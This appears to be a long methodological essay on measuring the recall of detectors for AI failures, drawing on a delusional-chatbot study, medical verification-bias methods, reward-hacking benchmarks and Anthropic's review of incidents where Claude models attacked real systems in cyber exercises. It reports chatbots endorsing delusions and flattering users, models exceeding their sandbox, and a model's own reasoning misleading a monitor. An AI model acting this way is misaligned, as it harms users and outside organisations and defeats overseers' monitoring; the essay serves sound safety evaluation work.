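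The clearest case is a code for chatbots that explain away counterevidence. All ten messages that the model originally picked fell below the final cutoff, and the human majority rejected all 20 test messages. The code therefore has a published accuracy of 100% with no correct detections. If the ten picks had still counted as flags, its accuracy would have been at most 50%.

Counting the 30 messages as flags would lower accuracy across all the codes from 78% to 73% and kappa from 0.57 to about 0.49. The change is modest, and a higher cutoff may well be better for these codes. But if the team chose the cutoff using the 560 messages, it can't also use them to measure how much the cutoff helps.

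### Rerunning the worst conversations

*DelusionEval* turned the logs into a test for other chatbots, using 16 of the codes that apply to chatbot messages. The researchers split the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and calculated how often each code appeared in each window. For each code, they selected windows above the 90th percentile as candidates, lowering the threshold for rare codes. GPT-5.1 then rated the candidates on coherence, how well they stood alone and how clearly they showed the behaviour. Eight researchers read the candidates and confirmed up to 50 windows per code, which produced 589 different conversation histories from 18 of the 19 participants.

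To test a chatbot, the researchers give it the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and ask for the next reply. They return to the original conversation for the next test, so the new reply never influences what follows. GPT-5.1 judges each reply against the relevant code.

Most of the selected conversations had come from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers gave the same conversations back to GPT-4o, it behaved much better than the original chatbots had:

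| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o's new replies |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Expressing a romantic or other special bond | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

Moore and colleagues write that they expected the gap because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations. This is regression to the mean. When researchers choose cases for an extreme result, a second measurement of them will usually be less extreme, because chance contributed to the first. A language model can answer the same message in different ways, and the selection favoured conversations where it happened to answer badly.

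The drop is larger when chance played a larger part in the selection. Suppose every reply has a 50% probability of being delusional, whatever the conversation, and researchers keep only ten-reply windows with at least eight delusional replies. About 5% of windows would qualify. In those windows, 82% of the original replies would be delusional, but only 50% of new replies would be. Now suppose a tenth of conversations produce delusional replies 90% of the time and the rest do so 30% of the time. Almost all the windows kept would come from the first group, and generating new replies would lower the rate only from 92% to 89%.

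The researchers also selected windows in which the chatbot had discouraged violence. GPT-4o discouraged violence in 7.2% of its new replies there, compared with 19.1% of the original replies. This fits regression to the mean particularly well, because a generally safer chatbot should have discouraged violence more often. But this code had only 20 windows, from four participants, and the corresponding rate for self-harm hardly changed, from 28.0% in the originals to 30.0% in the rerun.

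Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, though. For some codes, the rate among all chatbot messages in the logs is also known. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate for endorsing a delusion, using the same labelling method on the same 19 people's logs.

| What the chatbot does | All chatbot messages | Selected originals | GPT-4o's new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
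| Endorses a delusion | 28.6% | 85.4% | 36.7% |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| Gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 81.8% | 45.1% |
| Summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 75.2% | 21.7% |

If the selection had depended on chance alone, the new replies would return to roughly the average for all messages. If the conversations themselves encouraged the behaviour, the new replies should stay above it. Endorsement of delusions fell most of the way to the average, which would mean that the conversations mattered surprisingly little. Mehta and colleagues found the opposite. In their statistical model, a chatbot's own earlier delusional messages were the strongest influence keeping delusions going. (Their labels may exaggerate this, because the labelling model saw the three previous messages and may have been readier to mark a message that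 followed a delusional one.)

Summaries fell well below the average, which regression to the mean cannot explain. GPT-5.1 may have been a stricter judge of summaries than Gemini, which supplied the labels for all messages. The conditions of the rerun also differed from the original chats:

- GPT-4o saw at most 20 messages of context, while the original chatbots could draw on conversations that sometimes ran to thousands. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages of context raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points.
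- The original chatbots may have had system prompts, which are standing instructions from the company, and memories of earlier conversations. Moore and colleagues mention both as possible causes of the gap.
- The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and users may have talked to other versions. Only 64% of the original replies definitely came from GPT-4o, and the source of another 26% is unknown.

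Rerunning GPT-4o on windows drawn at random from the same logs would help separate these causes. Random windows would not regress to the mean, so any remaining gap would have to come from the missing context, the different version or the other conditions.

GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, 70.6 points below the rate for the original replies. But GPT-4o itself scored 35.9 points below the original replies when it was rerun, so under equal conditions GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-4o by 34.7 points, about half as much. Even that comparison may favour GPT-5.4, because the researchers chose conversations in which a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had gone wrong. Conversations in which GPT-5.4 would do worst were no more likely than others to be chosen.

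### No ordinary long chats for comparison

The original study has no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots at similar length without coming to harm, so it doesn't estimate how often the codes appear in ordinary long chats. Some of them must appear there fairly often. In one *DelusionEval* example, a user announces 30 days of sobriety and GPT-5.4 Nano congratulates them. Most people would consider the reply kind and sensible, but the judge gave it the maximum score for positive affirmation, a code that counts towards sycophancy.

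Suppose a code appears in 80% of delusional spirals, and one long chat in 1,000 is a spiral. If the code also appears in 10% of ordinary long chats, a chat that contains it has about a 0.8% chance of being a spiral. If the code appears in 70% of ordinary long chats, the chance is about 0.1%, hardly more than for a long chat picked at random. The logs of the 19 participants are equally consistent with the 10% and 70% rates.

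The lack of a comparison group also limits the study's findings about engagement. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This could mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who are already deeply involved express more of it. The correlation itself may not hold for other users, because everyone in the sample had already had a harmful experience.

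Neither follow-up study fills this gap, since both use logs from the same people. Mehta and colleagues report recall of 82% for the chatbot's delusional messages and 80% for the user's. These figures match the original test results for the two codes, so each is based on 20 messages, half of them picked by the model. Mehta and colleagues rule out using the method for diagnosis, population screening or automated enforcement, citing its imperfect accuracy and the selected sample.

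## Failures the detector missed and nobody reviewed

A team that reads every transcript its detector flags can calculate precision but not recall. Recall also depends on how many failures are in the transcripts the detector did not flag. The delusional-chat study lacked that number for suicidal messages.

Suppose a detector for "reports tests it never ran" flags 200 of 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm that 160 of the 200 are real failures. Precision is 80%. Recall is 100% if the other 99,800 transcripts contain no failures, but only 10% if they contain 1,440. The reviewers would reach the same verdicts on the flagged transcripts in either case.

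Medical researchers meet this problem when the reference standard is a biopsy or another procedure that few people with a negative test will undergo. Verification bias arises when a study checks positive results more often than negative ones and then treats the checked cases as representative of everyone. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) states that leaving out the unchecked cases makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

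### Weighting transcripts by their chance of review

To estimate what the detector missed, the team reads a random sample of 2,000 of the 99,800 unflagged transcripts and finds failures in two. If the team pools all the transcripts it has read, the detector caught 160 of the 162 failures, and recall appears to be 99%.

The pooled figure is wrong because the team read every flagged transcript but only about one in 50 of the others. The remedy is to weight each transcript by one divided by its chance of review. A flagged transcript counts once, and an unflagged one counts 99,800/2,000 = 49.9 times. The two failures therefore stand for about 100, and

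recall ≈ 160 / (160 + 2 × 49.9) = 62%

The same weights raise specificity from 98.0% to 99.96%.

The estimate of 100 missed failures comes from only two transcripts, so it is very uncertain. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 360, which puts recall anywhere from roughly 31% to 93%. If the archive really does contain 100 missed failures, other random samples of 2,000 would give these results:

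| Failures in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 76% |
| 2 | 27% | 62% |
| 3 | 18% | 52% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 44% or less |

About one team in eight would find no missed failures in its sample and might wrongly conclude that its detector catches everything. Even if the detector had missed 150 failures, a sample of 2,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so finding none rules out only totals above about 150. Recall could still be as low as 52%.

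*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design for algorithms that search hospital records and tests it on one that detects breast cancer recurrence. Reviewers had already read every patient's chart, so the researchers could calculate the algorithm's true recall, which was 63% among the 2,503 patients they could assess for a recurrence within three years. They then simulated reading only the flagged charts and a random 125 of the others, and repeated the draw 500 times. The recall estimates averaged close to 66%, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 45% to 87%.

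### Heart scans and the Begg–Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, for studies in which doctors rather than researchers decided whom to check. It assumes that unchecked patients with a given test result are as likely to be ill as checked patients with the same result. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of people who tested positive and negative, and let d₁ and d₀ be the shares of checked people in each group who had the disease. Then

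corrected recall = n₁d₁ / (n₁d₁ + n₀d₀)

This is the same weighting as before, with the chance of review estimated from the data. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies it to a heart scan for narrowed arteries. The reference standard was angiography, an invasive X-ray of the arteries, which only 471 of 2,688 patients had.

| | Disease | No disease | No angiography | Total |
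|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Scan negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among patients who had angiography, the scan found 195 of 200 cases, a recall of 97.5%. The correction applies the case rates in these patients to all patients with the same scan result. Of the 427 positive patients who had angiography, 195 were cases, which gives about 650 cases among all 1,423 positive patients. Of the 44 negative patients who had it, 5 were cases, which gives about 144 among all 1,265 negative patients. Corrected recall is 650/794, or 82%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 93%. Specificity rises from 14% to 59%.

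The assumption could easily be false. Doctors might have sent patients with a negative scan for angiography because of worrying symptoms that the data do not record. Disease would then be more common among those 44 patients than among the other 1,221, and the correction would overestimate the number of missed cases. When Arifin and Yusof accounted for the patients' age, corrected recall was 84%. A different method, which allows the decision to check a patient to depend on the disease itself, gave 71%. A safety team has the same problem if it reads unflagged transcripts only when a user complains. It would not need the assumption if it chose those transcripts at random.

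Checking the negatives by an easier method can also miss failures. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had angiography, and for the other 74 the researchers took a lack of later evidence of a clot to mean there was none. A safety team would be taking a similar shortcut if it counted an unflagged transcript as harmless because nobody complained, since developers who believed a false test report would have had no reason to complain.

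The correction also depends heavily on a few missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 40 of 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy. Corrected recall is 77% if two of the 40 turn out to have cancer, but 87% if only one does. The paper also describes a real study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer, which reported a corrected recall of 100%. No woman with a negative swab had turned out to have the disease, but only 122 of the 435 participants had received the reference examination. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

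The corrected recall is more stable when the unflagged sample contains more missed failures. A heart-scan study with 32 missed cases reported a corrected recall of 65%, and Cronin and Vickers estimate that it would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40. So a safety team most needs to find more failures in its unflagged sample.

### Reading more where misses are likely

If a detector gives each transcript a score, the team can sample more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose that 80 of the 100 missed failures are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. The team reads 600 of those 5,000 and 1,400 of the remaining 94,800, and weights the two groups by 8.3 and 68. On average, it will find about ten failures, compared with two in a simple random sample of 2,000. The standard error of the recall estimate falls from about 17 percentage points to 10. A simple random sample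 would need about 5,000 transcripts to match that.

The gain depends on how well the score predicts which unflagged transcripts are failures. If the 100 failures were spread evenly across all the unflagged transcripts, this split would do slightly worse than a simple random sample. A detector built from founding cases may well give its lowest scores to the failures that least resemble them, such as those where the agent writes that it has "verified the change", so the team needs to keep reading some low-scoring transcripts. If it read only the top 5,000 and the missed failures were spread evenly, it would conclude that the detector had missed about five and put recall at 97%.

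Tang, Blasingame and colleagues guard against this by reading a small random sample first and concentrating on high scores only if the misses seem to cluster there. In their simulations, the method reduced typical errors by about 4% when the score strongly predicted the misses. On the breast cancer records it gave no consistent improvement. Even a perfect allocation, calculated from the complete records, would have reduced the variance of the estimate by only 7% to 19%. The gain in my example above is much larger, and a team shouldn't count on one like it before seeing where its own misses lie.

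### Two scans for unauthorised access

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated target. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

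The search for these incidents began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic wanted to disclose them quickly and had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts.

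That search missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, so the first search had found at most 75% of the incidents. A weighted sample of the transcripts it covered would not have corrected for this omission, because the sample could not have included the missing batch.

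Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four is weak evidence about recall. Even if the four had been new cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall would extend down to 40%. But the company already had all four transcripts when it began the wider scan. They also came from exercises by the same partner with the same kind of misconfiguration, so a scan that could detect one would probably detect the others. Finding them again is a useful regression test, like rerunning the invented team's detector on its 12 founding cases.

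Two features of the scan are better evidence that it missed little. It covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as the first scan, so another forgotten batch is less likely. Its first stage also looked for internet access, which a model needs to break into an outside organisation's system over the internet. As long as the transcripts record the addresses the model contacted, a real incident should pass that stage whatever the model wrote about it.

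The second stage is more open to doubt because Claude had to judge what had happened. Checking a random sample of its decisions would help little with failures this rare. If people read 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts and found no missed incidents, up to about 9,200 could remain. They would have to read about a million to bring that limit below 30.

The claim that there was "nothing else of similar severity" also leaves room for less severe incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models in the company's internal evaluations had made use of various misconfigurations without compromising any outside system. The four incidents also exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

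### A revised diagnosis

The four models described their surroundings differently:

| Model | What it wrote about the systems it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly that they belonged to the exercise | It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the setup prevented this, and it continued until its computing budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | That the company was real but part of the exercise | It did not stop on realising that the company was real |
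| Claude Mythos 5 | That they were simulated, despite signs that they were real | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | That they were simulated, and later that they were real | It stopped |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By that account, the models had attacked real systems that they mistook for simulations. By September, the company thought the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had written.

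The new diagnosis came partly from experiments on Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment after only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to the upload. When they added stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model wrote that the systems might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the extra evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated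 alternative in 22% of replays.

These replays started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, which may have made bad behaviour more likely, and language models graded the results. The comparison between replays is still fairly convincing, because the same graders judged all of them. It means that detector builders can't rely much on the model's own account of an incident to decide whether it belongs to the category. A search for runs in which a model knowingly attacked a real system would have found Opus 4.7 and probably missed Mythos 5.

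### Monitors built before and after the incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The percentages in the table are shares of the model's turns or actions:

| Monitor | Main purpose | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors | Stop models from escaping test environments | Caught | Caught | Caught |
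| Cyber classifiers | Stop users from carrying out cyberattacks | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
| Auto-mode classifier | Stop coding agents from taking dangerous actions | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor | Find sabotage after the fact | About 1% flagged | About 50% flagged | Caught only because the model described the harm |

Anthropic's blocking monitors watch for a model that probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly obtains internet access, and end the task if they detect it. Anthropic reports that the monitors catch this behaviour reliably, but it built them in response to these incidents, so their recall on the incidents is only apparent.

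The cyber classifiers had a different purpose, so the incidents are a fairer test of them, but their success is still not very informative. All of them triggered almost as soon as they processed the instructions, because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Like the detector that flags every transcript in the archive, they would have stopped ordinary exercises too, which is why the company doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations.

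The offline monitor's results are the most useful because they include a failure with a visible cause. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat its actions as permitted. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But when they removed the research model's reasoning, the monitor no longer flagged anything, because the actions alone did not make the harm clear.

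A team could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises a flag. This rule would catch all three incidents, but because it is chosen to fit them, it would need testing on others. The failure on Mythos 5 also matters for the scan of 481 million transcripts, because the scan's second stage relied on a Claude model's judgement. If that model could read the reasoning, a similar incident could have misled it in the same way.

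### Estimating the total from two searches

A second search can help estimate how many failures remain unseen. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks.

Suppose two searches of an archive each find 50 failures, and 25 of these are the same. The second search found half of what the first had found. If the searches are independent, the second search probably found half of all the failures, so its 50 imply a total of 100. In general,

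estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Together the two searches found 75 different failures, so about 25 remain unseen. The method is attractive for rare failures because it doesn't require anyone to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

Two searches are independent if the second is just as likely to find a failure the first found as one the first missed. This is hard to achieve even when two teams never communicate, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 failures are blatant and 50 are vague. In the second row below, each search finds 80% of the blatant failures and 20% of the vague ones. In the third row, one search has those same rates, while the other finds 20% of the blatant failures and 80% of the vague ones. Every search still finds 50 failures.

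| Searches | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Truly unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Both better at blatant failures | 34 | 66 | 74 | 8 | 34 |
| Good at different kinds | 16 | 84 | 156 | 72 | 16 |

Two detectors built from the same founding cases will usually resemble the second row. They find and miss the same failures, so the estimate makes the search look nearly complete when a third of the failures are still unseen. Searches that complement each other find more failures but make the estimate too high.

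For the two Anthropic scans, the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents in total, which implies that none went unseen. This estimate is meaningless because the company already knew about all four before the second scan. Whenever a later search finds every known case, the estimate equals that search's own count. Reports from the victims would have been a more independent source, but the company could reach only two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed anything. If the two sources have no cases in common, the formula divides by zero. METR's investigation could provide a better second search if some of its staff looked for incidents without knowing which transcripts contained the known ones.

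### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Capture–recapture estimates how many failures remain, but not whether any are of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, applied earlier to disagreements between annotators, gives the chance that the next failure found will be of a new kind.

Suppose reviewers sort the 160 confirmed failures from the earlier example into 14 kinds, eight of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 8/160, or 5%. The estimate comes from setting aside each of the 160 failures in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 159. For eight of them, it does not. This treats each failure set aside as if it were the next one to arrive. The estimated 5% of new failures that are of unseen kinds could all belong to one moderately common kind or to dozens of rare ones.

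The 5% applies only to failures collected in the same way as the first 160, all of which the detector had flagged. The two failures in the random sample of unflagged transcripts represent about 100 of the roughly 260 failures in the archive. If both are of kinds that do not occur among the 160, the share of unfamiliar failures could be closer to 40% than to 5%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide the failures. If they sort the four Claude incidents by their common cause, a misconfigured exercise from one partner, all four are of one kind and the estimate is 0%. If they sort them by how each model reasoned, each incident is its own kind and the estimate is 100%. Four cases are too few to choose between these estimates. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended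 solution within its limits. It thinks its tests probably still leave out other situations.

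## Validation on cases that shaped neither category nor detector

Held-out cases are cases that influenced neither the category's definition nor the detector. A team can use them to test the detector, the written definition or the category's coverage. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that the other two would also pass.

### Testing the detector, the definition and the coverage

The team tests the detector by comparing its flags with the reference standard on fresh transcripts. It tests the definition by giving the codebook to annotators who did not help write it and measuring how well they agree. To test coverage, it collects failures that someone found without using the category, for example by tracing broken software releases back to what the agent had reported. It then counts how many fit the definition.

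| Test | What a good result shows | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Detector against the reference standard | The detector finds what the definition describes | Whether the definition leaves out important failures |
| New annotators with the codebook | Outsiders can apply the definition consistently | Whether the detector can apply it, and whether it describes the right thing |
| Failures found by other means | The definition covers failures that people run into | Whether the detector finds them, and whether there are others that nobody has found |

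Suppose engineers trace 30 broken releases to false reports about tests. Of the 30 reports, 18 fit the narrow definition of "reports tests it never ran", and the other 12 concern partial test runs. The detector flags 16 of the 18 and none of the 12. Its recall is 89% for the reports that fit the definition, but 53% for all 30 reports that led to broken releases.

The 30 releases are also a selected sample, since they would not include a false report about code that happened to work. But their selection did not depend on the wording of the founding cases, so they are still useful for validation.

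### Five steps, in order

The order matters because each step removes a chance to adjust something after seeing the results.

1. **Freeze the definition, the detector and the threshold.** For a prompted language model, this includes the exact prompt, the model version and its settings. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe the equivalent in medicine as applying a model as originally specified, without refitting it to the new data.

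2. **Separate test cases from development cases by incident, source, time or discoverer.** The right choice depends on the claim. A team that wants to know how the detector will do next month should test it on transcripts created after the freeze. If it plans to use the detector on another product, it should test on that product. If it worries that the founders only noticed one sort of failure, it should use failures that other people found.

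3. **Label the test cases without seeing the detector's output.**

4. **Score once.** The team reports this result even if it is disappointing. It can then read the misses and improve the detector, but from that moment those transcripts are development cases.

5. **Report intervals.** They should come with the counts behind them and with separate results for each source.

### How near-duplicates cross a random split

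Many teams skip the second step and divide their transcripts at random. Suppose a team has 100 failure transcripts, five from each of 20 incidents. The five transcripts from one incident share a user, a project and perhaps an oddly named test script. If the team randomly puts 50 transcripts in the development set and 50 in the test set, about 94% of the test transcripts will share an incident with at least one development transcript. A detector that catches all of those, and 65% of the others, will have a measured recall of 98% on the random split, but 65% if the team splits by incident.

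Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the leak with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to whether a fifth person has the disease. But if researchers record each person ten times and split the recordings at random into training and test sets, a classifier can get every test recording right by identifying the person from their speed and repeating their diagnosis from the training set.

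They found the same effect in real smartphone data when the task was to distinguish activities such as sitting and climbing stairs. With data from two people, the error rate was 2% when they split the data by recording and 27% when they split it by person. With 30 people, the error rate fell to between 7% and 9% when split by person and stayed at about 2% when split by recording. Almost half of the clinical studies they reviewed had split by recording.

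In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, the medical statisticians Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) call it "a misnomer" to describe the two halves of a random split as independent, because both come from the same source even if no patient appears in both.

Shared prompts are a less obvious kind of near-duplicate. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets into a benchmark for detecting reward hacking. Several of these datasets pair the same prompt with a response that cheats and one that does not, and a random split can put one response in training and the other in the test. A detector that has seen the cheating response can then learn what cheating looks like on that exact task, even though the prompt occurs with both labels and so doesn't reveal which one applies. They therefore kept all examples with an identical prompt on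 the same side of the split, but acknowledge that paraphrased prompts could still end up on both sides.

### Reward-hacking detectors on different sources

In the main RH-Detect test, six language models with no additional training for the task judged 5,021 responses from six of the eleven datasets. Each model estimated the probability that a response was reward hacking.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if three failures score 90, 70 and 40, and three harmless cases score 60, 20 and 10, the failure scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't replace recall, the share of failures detected at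 a given threshold. With a threshold of 50, this detector misses one of the three failures.

The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 when Quan and colleagues pooled all the responses, but its six separate AUROCs averaged 0.943. Pooling can inflate a detector's AUROC because it compares obvious failures from one source with obviously harmless responses from another.

Recall varied much more. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools. For the four strongest models with results on all six datasets, recall at a fixed threshold was 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on these two than on the other four. The published accuracy figures imply that Qwen's recall was about 70% on these two and about 95% on the others.

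The drop shows how much recall can differ between sources. It is not evidence of overfitting, because nobody had fitted these models to the four easier datasets. A team that tested its detector only on those four would have greatly overestimated its recall on long agent transcripts, even with no leakage.

It is hard to say what makes MALT and TRACE difficult, because they differ from the other four datasets in length, format, mix of behaviours and how the examples were produced. People also verified the labels in MALT and TRACE, while a language model verified those in School of Reward Hacks, the largest of the other four. Another language model may be more likely to agree with such labels.

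Quan and colleagues then tested whether training helps on an unfamiliar source. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each dataset in turn. Accuracy in the table is at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset left out | AUROC before training | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | 76% | 97% |
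| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | 69% | 90% |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | 93% | 83% |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | 89% | 89% |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | 58% | 57% |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | 77% | 63% |

AUROC improved on five of the six datasets, and the average rose from 0.859 to 0.895. At the fixed threshold, however, accuracy rose clearly on only two datasets and fell on three, including Matonski, where AUROC had improved slightly. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset after seeing the labels would have hidden these weaker results, so the threshold has to be frozen too.

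The same kind of training and testing on all six datasets gave an AUROC of 0.997. That figure is pooled and the 0.895 is an average, so the gap between them isn't exact, but the problem with School of Reward Hacks isn't visible in the pooled figure.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar gap in a different detection task, in which classifiers were trained to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. AUROC was 0.997 on new prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on datasets left out of training entirely. Some of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier could get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because there were also sizeable gaps on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

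### A taxonomy that has to pass a test

Some of the researchers behind MAST have since automated the creation of taxonomies. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which uses language models to read one agent system's traces and write failure categories for that system. AdaMAST accepts a taxonomy only after annotators have applied it to held-out traces.

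In each round, four language models annotate five traces. The models first look for errors independently, keep those that at least two of them support, and then assign them to categories. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure and a coverage score reaches 0.70. If not, it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

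Having annotators label new traces in each round is a better test than having them relabel the founding traces, but it gives a taxonomy several chances to pass. A taxonomy with a 30% chance of passing each round would pass within five rounds 83% of the time, even if it never improved. The annotators also carry decision rules and examples from one round to the next, so people who use the taxonomy without those rules may agree less often. A final round with a frozen taxonomy and no retries would give a cleaner measure of agreement.

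Cemri and colleagues say that this procedure shows only that annotators can apply a taxonomy consistently. To test whether the categories are correct, they used TRAIL, a set of 117 traces in which four software engineers had marked errors using 20 handwritten categories. A panel of language models labelled the traces twice, once with TRAIL's own categories and once with categories that AdaMAST generated. Kappa with the engineers' labels was 0.516 for the handwritten categories and 0.682 for the generated ones. This is surprising because the engineers had worked with the handwritten set. The result concerns broad areas of failure, so individual categories could still be wrong.

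### Agreement between different methods

The engineers' labels are useful because people made them. Four language models reading the same transcript are much closer to one method used four times than to four independent methods.

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made this point about personality and ability tests in 1959. Scores from two questionnaires may agree because both measure the same trait, or because some people tend to tick "yes" on any questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Results for the same trait should be similar under different methods, and they should agree more closely than results for different traits measured by one method.

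A safety team could score each coding session for two failures: false test reports and edits to files outside the task. It could use two methods, a language model that reads the transcript and a program that checks the computer's records of which commands ran and which files changed. The table gives two invented sets of correlations.

| Scores compared | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
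| False test reports, by model and by program | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| False test reports and stray edits, both by model | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| False test reports and stray edits, both by program | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The result is worrying if the model's scores for two different failures agree with each other more than the model and the program agree on false reports. If the program also finds that the two failures rarely occur together, the model is probably responding to something else that affects both scores, such as a careless tone.

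### How many fresh failures are enough

If a detector's true recall is R, it will catch all of n independent failures with probability R^n. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of R that makes this probability 2.5%:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

| Fresh failures caught | Lower 95% limit for recall |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% |
| 53 of 54 | 90% |
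| 72 of 72 | 95% |

So even if all 12 of the invented team's cases had been fresh, the detector's perfect score would have been compatible with a recall of 74%. The detector would have to catch 36 of 36 failures, or 53 of 54, to put the lower limit on recall above 90%.

The formula assumes that the failures are independent. If 36 transcripts come from only three incidents, they may provide little more evidence than three independent failures, for which the lower limit is 29%.

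Medical guidance recommends testing on more cases. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and preferably 200. This advice is for rules that estimate a patient's risk, which are harder to check than a yes-or-no flag, but 100 failures is not excessive for a detector. If a detector catches 65 of 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 55% to 74%.

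Finding the failures usually takes the most work. If one transcript in ten contains a failure, a random sample needs about 360 transcripts to yield 36 failures, and if only one in 1,000 does, it needs about 36,000.

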